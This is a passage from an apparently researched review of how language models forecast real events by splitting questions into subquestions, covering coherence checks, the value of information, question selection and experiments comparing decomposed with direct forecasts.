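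All these scores measure agreement with human rankings, not calibration, so they could miss the overconfidence that double counting causes. Qiu and colleagues describe their estimates as calibrated but concede in an appendix that the data are too sparse for a strong analysis of calibration. When they used ANCHOR to check facts, they counted a claim as supported only if its probability was above 90%, which suggests that the probabilities tend to be too high.

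### Filling in a network that experts designed

If experts have already worked out how the factors depend on each other, the language model only has to supply the probabilities. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies in a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For example, the table for lung cancer might list one probability for smokers and another for nonsmokers.

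In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in the probability tables of 80 published Bayesian networks on subjects from healthcare to finance. They measured how far the resulting distributions were from the published ones. This tests the models' probabilities directly, unlike the human rankings of BIRD and ANCHOR.

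All the ordinary models tested did better than a table that gives every possibility an equal chance. Asking about each possibility separately and rescaling the answers to add up to 100% usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, which supports Wagner and Abend's view that they are the wrong quantity to use for events in the world. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than ordinary models from the same developers, and telling a model to skip its reasoning made no overall difference.

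Beating equal chances is a low bar, as Nafar and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates were most useful as a starting point for a small amount of data:

P(event) = (α × model's estimate + times the event happened) ÷ (α + number of cases)

Here α is the number of real cases the model's estimate counts as. If the model says 75%, α is 10, and the event happened in one of five observed cases, the combined estimate is (7.5 + 1) ÷ 15, or 57%. GPT-4o's estimates combined with three data points were typically closer to the published tables than estimates from 30 data points alone. With 10,000 data points, the data alone gave the closest estimates. A forecaster could similarly combine a model's estimate of how long the House of Lords will take with the records of a few comparable bills.

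The networks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Experts had also already chosen the variables and drawn the arrows, so the experiment did not test the step where double counting arises.

### Coherence as a check

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody could bet against them and be certain to profit. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how far language models' probabilities are from coherent.

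In one example, a model assigned a 40.00% chance to a stock's return falling slightly and a 38.33% chance to it rising slightly. These add up to 78.33%, but the model's separate estimate for the combined range was 81.67%. If bets were priced at these probabilities, someone could buy a bet on each of the two ranges, sell a bet on the combined range, and keep the difference whatever the stock did.

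This check doesn't require knowing the outcome. Comparing a direct estimate with the product or sum of its parts doesn't either, and it tests a single rule.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules on several language models. They counted a violation if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows five of the rules, with results for questions from prediction websites. The correlations compare how badly different forecasters broke each rule with their Brier scores:

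| What the rule compares | Rule | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Two wordings of one question | The probabilities are equal | 56% | 0.57 |
| A chain of two conditions | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |
| A chain of three conditions | The same, with a third factor | 30% | 0.78 |
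| Conditional cases | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 47% | 0.20 |

Consistency on chains best predicted accuracy. On a second set of questions, written from news articles, the correlations for chains were still 0.71 and 0.75, while those for opposites and conditional cases were slightly negative. Better models may be better at both forecasting and consistency, so these correlations don't show that making a forecaster consistent would make it more accurate.

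### What happened when researchers enforced coherence

Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. A program generated related questions, asked the model for their probabilities, and replaced the original forecast with one that fitted the rule. If the model gave a bill a 35% chance of passing and a 75% chance of not passing, for example, the corrected forecast would be about 30%. They applied the correction up to four times. The original Brier score on the news questions was 0.185:

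| Rule enforced | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.201–0.204 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.174–0.176 |
| Both of the above | 0.188–0.202 |
| Conditional cases | 0.171–0.173 |

The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy. Making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% made the Brier score about 10% worse and the forecasts less consistent on chains.

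Conditional cases did best, with a Brier score 6 to 8% lower. This is encouraging for decomposition, since each correction amounts to asking three subquestions and combining the answers by formula. But Paleka and colleagues did not compare this method with a model that considers the same related questions before answering, though they suggest doing so in future work. The gain might come from the extra questions rather than the formula.

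Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, provide evidence on this with a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions of it, and had GPT-5.1 research and forecast each separately. They then compared ways of reconciling the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nested events |
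|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Have a small trained model reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −83% |

(Nested events are those where one implies another, such as winning an election by at least 5% and winning it by at least 1%.)

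The two methods that achieved perfect coherence did the least for accuracy, and one of them reduced it. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, about as much as moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set did. So most of the benefit seems to have come from the evidence that GPT-5.1 gathered for the related questions. But the small model's training also used real outcomes, so the comparison doesn't fully separate better use of evidence from learned corrections to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

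Yuan and colleagues give an example of how correcting incoherent forecasts can make one of them worse. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

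Even in the second case, the total squared error against the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving to the nearest coherent set of probabilities always reduces this total, because the true probabilities are themselves coherent. But the reduction is guaranteed only for the total across all the related questions. If a forecaster cares about one main question, the correction may move error from a bad subanswer into a good direct estimate.

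### Why coherent probabilities can still be wrong

Coherence limits how probabilities relate to each other, but many different sets of numbers can satisfy it. The invented chain for the Sentencing Bill gave 20%, but a chain of 98%, 80% and 90% would give 71%. Both are coherent, and judging which is closer to the truth requires knowledge of Parliament. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes the checks for opposites, rewordings and conditional cases. It fails the check for chains, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which may be one reason chains were more informative about accuracy.

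Among the 15 recent models that Andrews and Sarkar compared on stock returns, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while their incoherence, measured by the guaranteed profit from betting against them, varied about a hundredfold.

Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 related questions about a stock in one reply, its incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because it could make the numbers fit together. Its separate answers became much less coherent when the prompt told it to calculate the fraction of past returns in each range and then adjust those estimates by judgment. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also made them much less coherent. The model usually gave the same answer when asked again, so averaging repeated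 answers helped only a little.

Training can improve coherence too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast real events reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules by 15%, although it became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes penalizing incoherence directly during training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency alone could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. Yuan and colleagues guarded against this by giving roughly equal weight to coherence, the Brier score on real outcomes, and closeness to the original forecasts.

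## Which subquestions are worth asking

A forecaster also has to choose good subquestions, because a forecast can follow all the rules of probability and still leave out the most important fact. A subquestion is valuable if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot, which the forecaster can estimate before knowing the answer. Language models that reason before answering choose questions well in guessing games but much less well for real events, and they are poor at predicting which questions their own forecasts will depend on.

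### What an answer is worth

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 50% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A subquestion has two equally likely answers, one of which would move the forecast to 80% and the other to 20%. Either way the expected score becomes 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so knowing the answer is worth 0.09. If the answers would move the forecast only to 55% or 45%, the expected score is 0.2475 and the saving is 0.0025. A movement six times as large is worth 36 times as much, because

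value of a subquestion = average of (forecast after the answer − forecast before it)²

A calibrated forecaster who updates correctly stays calibrated, so the whole saving is a gain in refinement. When the subquestion is whether some other event B happens, the formula becomes

value = P(B) × P(not B) × [P(A given B) − P(A given not B)]²

In the invented numbers for the Sentencing Bill, the Lords had a 30% chance of finishing their committee stage by the end of November. The bill had a 50% chance of making its deadline if they finished by then and a 7% chance if they didn't. Knowing whether they would finish by then reduces the expected score of 0.16 by 0.039, or about a quarter. In another hypothetical case, there is a 2% chance that the government will fast-track the bill, which would raise its chances from 20% to 90%. Knowing whether it will do so reduces the expected score by only 0.010,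 because the answer is nearly always No.

These values assume that the forecaster learns the answer. In October nobody knew when the committee stage would end, and a forecaster who merely estimates a 30% chance has learned nothing. Subquestions can improve a forecast made today only if somebody can answer them today, or if they lead a model to use a fact it had overlooked. Questions about later events still help forecasters decide what to watch.

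A subquestion is worth less when its answer is uncertain. In the opening example, suppose the source of the answer is right 80% of the time. The forecast should move only to 68% or 32%, and the value of asking falls from 0.09 to 0.032. A forecaster who ignores the doubt and still says 80% or 20% gains only 0.018. If the source is right less than 75% of the time, ignoring the doubt gives a worse expected score than not asking at all. This is a practical risk for language models because they often fail to carry the uncertainty in their subanswers through to the final answer.

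The log score gives a similar measure of value, in bits. A 50% forecast has one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no question can have. Moving it to 80% or 20% removes 0.28 bits, and moving it to 55% or 45% removes 0.007.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of getting valuable subquestions from experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts, most of them in AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, usually for several dates before 2100, that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram showing how each one raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome.

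The researchers turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed this screen. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

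Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best interview question was about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response to them. The superforecasters expected its answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

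This is a large relative gain, but popular questions are an easy standard to beat, since nobody wrote them to be informative about extinction. Also, the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. With so few forecasters, one person's strong opinion could put a question at the top.

The one-minute screen was also unreliable. It eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, which the researchers later brought back. They also included a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the ranking, and experts later ranked it second among the questions resolving by 2030.

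A subquestion's value also depends on who is asking it. One question was whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030. The superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, thought a Yes answer would multiply that risk by 13. The experts, who started at 17%, thought it would nearly double the risk.

### How many to ask

More subquestions bring more information, but each also brings another chance of error. Suppose the first answer is worth 0.04 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, because it partly repeats what the forecaster already knows. Suppose also that weighing each answer adds an unrelated random error of 0.1 to the final probability, which raises the expected Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01:

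| Subquestions | Value of the answers | Cost of the errors | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.000 |

With these numbers, two or three subquestions are best and eight are no better than none. The result depends on how quickly the value falls and how large the errors are, and neither necessarily follows such a simple pattern.

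Andradóttir and Bier studied this problem for conditional cases in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997). A forecaster who divides past bills into ten kinds instead of two has fewer examples of each, and so can't be expected to estimate each kind as well. Earlier analyses had assumed that the number of cases made no difference to how well each was estimated. Andradóttir and Bier let both the precision of the estimates and the informativeness of the split change with the number of cases. Depending on how these change, splitting may never help, always help, or help only near the best number of cases. Earlier work had missed the possibility that it always helps.

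The forecaster's choice of cases also matters. In *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (1998), Andradóttir and Bier compare it to stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups that differ from each other but have similar members. A good split similarly produces cases with very different forecasts and little uncertainty within each. The comparison holds only if the forecaster knows fairly precisely how likely each case is. An error in that probability moves the final forecast in proportion to the gap between the cases' forecasts, so the most informative split is also the most sensitive to such errors.

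### Choosing questions in games

Researchers often use the game Twenty Questions to test how well models choose questions. A player identifies a hidden animal or object by asking yes-or-no questions. The standard measure is expected information gain, the average number of bits by which an answer reduces uncertainty. If 16 animals are equally likely, a question that divides them in half gains one bit. Asking "Is it a penguin?" gains 0.34 bits on average, because the answer is probably "no", which rules out only one animal.

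Models don't reliably ask the most informative question first. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes a simple remedy in which the model writes five questions, estimates the information gain of each from a list of possible answers, and asks the one with the highest estimate. When guessing an animal, models that did this needed fewer turns. *GuessingGame* (2025) found that average information gain fell sharply when a model asked several questions of the same type in a row, such as whether something was in New York and then whether it was in Germany. Weaker models could match stronger ones if the prompt led them to ask better questions.

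*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with a Bayesian agent, a program that updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. For Twenty Questions, the agent relied on the model's own judgments of how each animal would fit each question. Without reasoning, all five models gave the correct animal a final probability at least 30 percentage points below the agent's. Reasoning made the gap much smaller in the three models that had a reasoning mode.

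Filbry and colleagues also tested whether such models still need outside help to choose questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) provides this help by asking the model only for small judgments, such as whether a given animal can swim, and using a program to calculate the information gain. Filbry and colleagues instead told reasoning models to list up to ten animals that were still possible, think of up to ten questions, and ask the one with the highest information gain. The models identified the animals about as well this way as with BED-LLM. So a reasoning model can choose good questions if the prompt explains how and the model can list the possible answers.

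Models do worse when they have to work out which facts are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models logic problems that lacked one or more of the facts needed to solve them. The models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20% of the time. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only modestly.

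On Huang and colleagues' logic and biology problems, models often obtained more of the necessary facts when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. These results favor self-ask over a list of questions written in advance. But on some mathematics problems, models limited to one question per turn stopped too early and guessed.

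A model can also fail to make use of the answers to good questions. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished game of Twenty Questions, some identified the object much more reliably than others. Training can improve the choice of questions, but the improvement may be narrow. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that when models were trained to imitate a Bayesian agent's questions, the skill did not transfer to a type of puzzle left out of the training.

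### Choosing questions about real events

A forecaster has no list of 16 animals. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested question choice on 293 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news and prices serve as probabilities. Each model received up to ten news articles and wrote one subquestion that would have an answer within a given 30-day window. A separate model determined when the answer became public, and the researchers measured how much the market price changed around that time:

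| | Average value in bits | Equivalent movement from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions by Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models | 0.016 | to 57% or 43% |
| Questions by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst | 0.009 | to 56% or 44% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | to 55% or 45% |
| The moment of the largest change, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% or 29% |

Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than a random moment. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, because many large price changes come from surprises that no question could have anticipated. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the subquestion, but the measure is not just noise, since more capable models wrote more informative questions (a correlation of 0.90).

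To check whether the answers were useful, Dai and colleagues gave them to three smaller models. Knowing the answer to Claude Opus 4.6's subquestion improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. This overstates the benefit in practice, because the answers dated from after the forecast.

Small differences in a subquestion's wording had large effects on its score. One question was whether the items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market, and Claude's subquestion scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's subquestion scored 0.002 bits.

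### What the model doesn't think to ask

Self-generated subquestions won't cover a consideration if the model lacks the information that it matters. Suppose a model gives the Sentencing Bill a 60% chance because it doesn't account for the gaps the Lords normally leave between the stages of a bill. Its subquestions are whether the government has a majority in the Commons and whether the main parties support the bill. If both answers are encouraging, it raises its forecast to 75%. Every subanswer may be correct, but the forecast is now less accurate because the subquestions omit the same fact as the direct estimate. Asking the model again may not help, since its errors on a question tend to recur.

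People have a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. When researchers remove some of the branches, people assign too little probability to "all other problems". Psychologists call this pruning bias. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* links it to partition dependence, which was weaker in people who knew more about the subject but still affected leading experts in decision analysis.

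*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which questions their forecasts will depend on. It defines a crux as a factual question on which several forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, read scouting reports for 59 college basketball games and forecast each game nine times. The researchers extracted the cruxes by comparing the forecasts in pairs. Separately, the model predicted the cruxes from the same reports without seeing any forecasts. For one game, it predicted a crux about whether free throws would be decisive, while the forecasts disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

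Reber and colleagues grouped questions with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Only 13.4% did, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels. So the predicted questions differed systematically from the ones that divided the forecasts. Asking for more specific questions did not increase the overlap. On 15 Metaculus events, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling, but the model predicted those cruxes without the search results used for the forecasts.

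The study counts every crux equally, so the ones the model missed may have had little effect on accuracy. It also can't detect a consideration that all the forecasts omit, because they don't disagree about it. These omissions may be the ones that reduce accuracy most.

### Looking beyond the model's own list

Retrieval is the most direct remedy, because a document can mention something the model's own subquestions would miss. It probably works best if the model reads general background on the bill before writing subquestions, since narrow searches based on its first ideas may have the same gaps as those ideas. But having the evidence doesn't guarantee good questions. The basketball model had every scouting report, and the models in Dai and colleagues' test had recent news.

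A second model could write the questions instead. This helps if it knows something the first does not, but models may think of much the same things. Dai and colleagues found that different models' subquestions for the same event had an average similarity in meaning of 0.75, where 1 is identical. Some similarity is inevitable because the questions concern the same event. Reber and colleagues tried three models in each role, and in every combination the predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than shuffled labels would. A human expert may add more than another model, but at a much higher cost.

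Varying the prompt takes less compute than running the whole forecast several times, but it revealed far fewer cruxes in Reber and colleagues' experiments. They used five differently worded prompts for the basketball games and eleven for the Metaculus events. With repeated runs, two forecasts of a basketball game gave about four distinct cruxes and nine gave 28, with no sign of levelling off. On Metaculus, the number levelled off at about five.

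This suggests writing subquestions after drafting some forecasts, rather than before. If some drafts for the Sentencing Bill assume one committee day in the Lords and others assume three, the model should find out how many days the Lords have scheduled. Reber and colleagues did not test whether answering such questions makes the final forecast more accurate.

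## Forecasting experiments with language models

Three experiments have compared language models' forecasts of real events with and without subquestions. In one, a second model researched each subquestion online, and the final forecasts became better calibrated and slightly more accurate. In another, models answered the subquestions from memory within a single reply, and accuracy hardly changed. In the third, the gain was large, but the forecasts without subquestions came from a prompt that forbade any reasoning. None of the experiments allowed as much research or reasoning for the forecasts without subquestions as for those with them, so the gains may not come from splitting the question.

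### Subquestions with their own research

Bosse and colleagues tested decomposition on a random sample of 500 of their 1,499 questions. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, although its prompt allowed as few as one. The researchers told the agent in its prompt that it belonged to a team of forecasters, and that colleagues who did not know the main question would forecast the subquestions. Each subquestion therefore needed its own background information and exact rules for deciding the answer. The researchers also asked for subquestions that would help with the final forecast, differed clearly from each other and had "high entropy", meaning that the answer was far from certain.

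GPT-5 then researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast with all the results in view:

| Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without subquestions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With subquestions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

The gain came entirely from better calibration. The forecasts with subquestions were slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. If both sets had been perfectly recalibrated, the direct forecasts would have had the better Brier score, 0.115 against 0.124. Recalibration is imperfect in practice, and with about 50 forecasts in each bin, this difference may be noise. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the subquestions made the final forecasts more informative.

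The overall improvement is also uncertain. Bosse and colleagues resampled the 500 questions with replacement 10,000 times, and the forecasts with subquestions had the lower Brier score in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard, even for a one-sided test. They would have needed roughly 1,550 questions, slightly more than their whole set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size with an ordinary two-sided test.

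The direct forecasts may also have done worse on the 500 questions by chance. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro with the same kind of research and no subquestions had a calibration error of 0.013, half its error on the 500 questions. An error of 0.008 is a much smaller improvement over 0.013 than over the 500-question figure.

One source of the calibration error was a bias toward Yes. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested on the full set gave average forecasts between 37 and 42%, but only about 29% of the events happened. An average forecast of 40% when 29% of events happen implies a calibration error of at least 0.11², or 0.012. The researchers noticed that large institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it. The Sentencing Bill question is similar. A subquestion about how long the House of Lords takes to consider a bill could correct this bias, but the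 researchers did not analyze which subquestions changed the forecasts.

### Decomposition within a single reply

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether changing the prompt alone can improve a model's forecasts. The team included Tetlock and Mellers, who had led the Good Judgment Project. The researchers took 100 questions with answers due in December 2024 from ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting, and gave them to GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed one idea.

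Three of the prompts asked for decomposition. The Fermi prompt told the model to break the question into smaller parts, estimate each from general knowledge and combine them. The event prompt asked for the probability of each key event, and the time prompt for the probability in each period before the deadline. The model had to do everything in one reply, without searching for news:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% | Average forecast |
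|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points | 45.3% |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 | 15.2 points | 42.7% |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 points | 42.8% |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points | 43.5% |
| Split by time period | −0.008 | 16.2 points | 43.7% |
| Split into events | +0.007 | 16.7 points | 46.0% |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 points | 45.6% |
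| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points | 47.6% |

Of the changes shown, only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was statistically significant in the main analysis. The researchers seem to have corrected their p-values twice for the number of prompts, but correcting them once leads to the same conclusion. A simpler analysis also found significant gains for the two prompts about similar cases and base rates, but none for decomposition. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.011, so a gain as large as the 0.009 in Bosse and colleagues' experiment is unlikely for the Fermi and event prompts, but not for the time prompt.

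All three decomposition prompts moved forecasts further from 50%. This improves the Brier score if the greater confidence is justified, but can worsen it otherwise. The models had little information about these events, and their scores of 0.208 to 0.227 were only slightly better than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score. Step-by-step reasoning and the Fermi prompt moved forecasts equally far but had opposite effects on the score, so the size of the shift does not explain which prompts helped.

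The average forecast is a better guide to whether a prompt helped. Across all 37 prompts, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.66 between the average forecast and the change in Brier score, so prompts that lowered the forecasts tended to improve accuracy. A bias toward Yes in the models would produce this pattern. For example, if 30% of the 100 events happened, lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would improve the Brier score by 0.007, half the improvement from the best prompt. Part of the apparent benefit of thinking about similar cases may therefore come from lower forecasts overall, rather than from better distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't.

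In the Bayesian prompt, Schoenegger and colleagues told the models to start with a prior probability and update it for every new piece of information. They suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Double counting overlapping facts could also explain the result.

### When a prompt asks for only half of a decomposition

A second study used the same questions, added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and tested 18 longer prompts. One of them, which superforecasters had written for ForecastBench, was significantly worse than the control (+0.023). It also comes closest to splitting a question into conditional cases. With this prompt, the model gives its odds for the event, thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds for each one assuming it is true, and then gives final odds.

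This prompt omits two of the three numbers needed in the formula for conditional cases: the probability of the related statement, and the probability of the event if that statement is false. In the invented Sentencing Bill example, the direct forecast is 20%. The bill's chances rise to 50% if the Lords finish their committee stage by the end of November, and to 90% if the government fast-tracks it. The first condition has a 30% chance and the second only 2%, so considering them should leave the forecast at 20%. A model that averages the three forecasts without accounting for how likely each condition is gets 53%.

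The published averages are consistent with such an error. The mean forecast with this prompt was 50%, while model averages across all prompts included 41.5% for o1 and 44.8% for Llama. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test a version that asked for the missing numbers, so the result is evidence against using incomplete conditional cases, not against the full formula.

Another prompt in the study described the model as a superforecaster and listed Tetlock's commandments, including advice to break hard problems into parts. It changed the Brier score by only −0.002. None of the 18 prompts significantly improved accuracy, and adding the two reasoning models made little difference to the results.

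### GPT-4 and the multiplied probabilities

niplav's experiment found a much larger effect. On 100 Metaculus questions that resolved after GPT-4's training data ended, the prompt asking for a chain of conditions had a log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for a direct forecast. The first score is equivalent to giving what happened a probability of 81% every time, and the second to 64%. niplav had put a 75% probability on the direct forecasts doing better, because multiplying probabilities tends to push the result toward zero.

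The direct prompt required GPT-4 to give only the probability, with "no other words or explanation". GPT-4 had no hidden reasoning mode, so it had to choose a number without any working. The chain prompt required it to write out its reasoning. The two prompts therefore differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, as well as in whether it split the question.

Even the downward push may have helped. If most of the 100 questions resolved No, a prompt that lowers every forecast will improve the score without separating the questions that resolved Yes from those that resolved No. If as few as 5% resolved Yes, a forecaster who always said 5% would score −0.20, about the same as GPT-4 with the chain. niplav does not report the sample's base rate or split the score into calibration and refinement, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gain came from lowering the forecasts.

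niplav's own explanation is that the chain does make forecasts too low, but that it also makes the model think more carefully, and the second effect is larger. If so, a plain instruction to think step by step might do better still, as niplav guessed but did not test. Schoenegger and colleagues' results give the guess some support, since step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by 0.011 and splitting into events worsened it by 0.007. Their models were newer, though, and the event prompt was less precise than niplav's, which spelled out that each probability had to assume the earlier conditions.

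### More thinking, more information or a better method

The three experiments differ in what the model received along with its subquestions:

| Experiment | How the model got subanswers | New information | Direct forecast for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | Another model searched the web for each one | Yes | Same final model, with the original research only |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | From memory, in one reply | No | Plain request for a probability |
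| niplav | From memory, in one reply | No | Probability only, with no reasoning allowed |

In a single reply, subquestions can only help a model use what it already knows. Bosse and colleagues used separate calls, which isolated each subquestion from the main question, as in factored cognition, and also gave it its own search. But the extra searches are useful in themselves, and GPT-5 might have found the same facts if a researcher had told it to spend the same effort on a second round of general research.

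Bosse and colleagues included no such comparison. They aimed to show that extra effort improves scores on their questions, which they could do without establishing whether the benefit comes from the subquestions or the research. That distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding how to build a forecasting system.

Research on the subquestions also took place on 23 October, two days after the main research, with some retries on 27 October. This is probably a minor advantage. Learning the answer to a typical question would lower its Brier score by 0.141, so the later news would have had to settle about 32 of the 500 questions to produce the whole gain. However, a handful of surprises on which the direct forecasts were badly wrong could have had the same effect.

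Averaging extra forecasts can help even without new information. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten forecasts for each question, the Brier score fell by 6.6%, close to the 6.4% fall in Bosse and colleagues' experiment with subquestions. The models and questions were different, but the similar results show that repeating the forecast is a serious alternative to asking subquestions, and it is much simpler.

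A better experiment would compare at least four versions of the same forecast: a direct forecast, a direct forecast with extra general research, one with subquestions but no extra research, and one with researched subquestions. All four would need the same date and, as far as possible, the same amount of computation. The difference between the second and fourth would measure the value of decomposition itself. This difference is likely to be smaller than 0.009, so detecting it would probably take several thousand questions.

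### Subquestions as search queries

A forecasting system can also use subquestions only to decide what to look up. In a system that Danny Halawi and colleagues built in 2024, a language model broke the question into subquestions, turned them into search queries, and based its forecast on the news articles it found. The model did not have to give each subquestion a probability and combine the probabilities by a formula, so a bad subquestion did little more than waste a search.

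These early systems used searches set in advance. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, summarizes Halawi and colleagues' result as better than chance but worse than the human crowd. In Lu's own later tests, OpenAI's o3 received summaries of up to 30 news articles per question, but no subquestions, and had a Brier score of 0.135 on 334 Metaculus questions. A group of expert forecasters was still significantly more accurate on the questions both answered.

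More recent systems let the model search repeatedly. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one from the investment firm Bridgewater that works as follows:

1. Several agents research the question independently. Each chooses its own searches and can base the next one on what it has just found.
2. Each agent writes down its reasoning and a probability.
3. A supervisor, which is another language model, reads all the reasoning and looks for points on which the agents disagree or are unclear.
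4. The supervisor searches for answers to those points and produces a combined forecast.
5. A formula corrects the result for the models' usual biases.

The first step resembles self-ask, since each search can follow from the last answer. The supervisor's searches are subquestions too, but it writes them after seeing complete forecasts. It often uses them to find a base rate or check a fact that one of the agents relied on.

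The supervisor reads finished forecasts, so it doesn't have to predict where they will disagree, a task that Reber and colleagues found models do poorly. Because the agents search independently, they are also less likely to all miss the same fact.

The extra searches seem to be important. When Alur and colleagues instead asked a model to read the forecasts, judge their merits and choose a final number, the result was substantially less accurate than a simple average. The model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. Asking it to settle specific disagreements worked better, but this changed both the task and the information available. As in Bosse and colleagues' experiment, it is therefore unclear whether the questions or the additional research made the difference.

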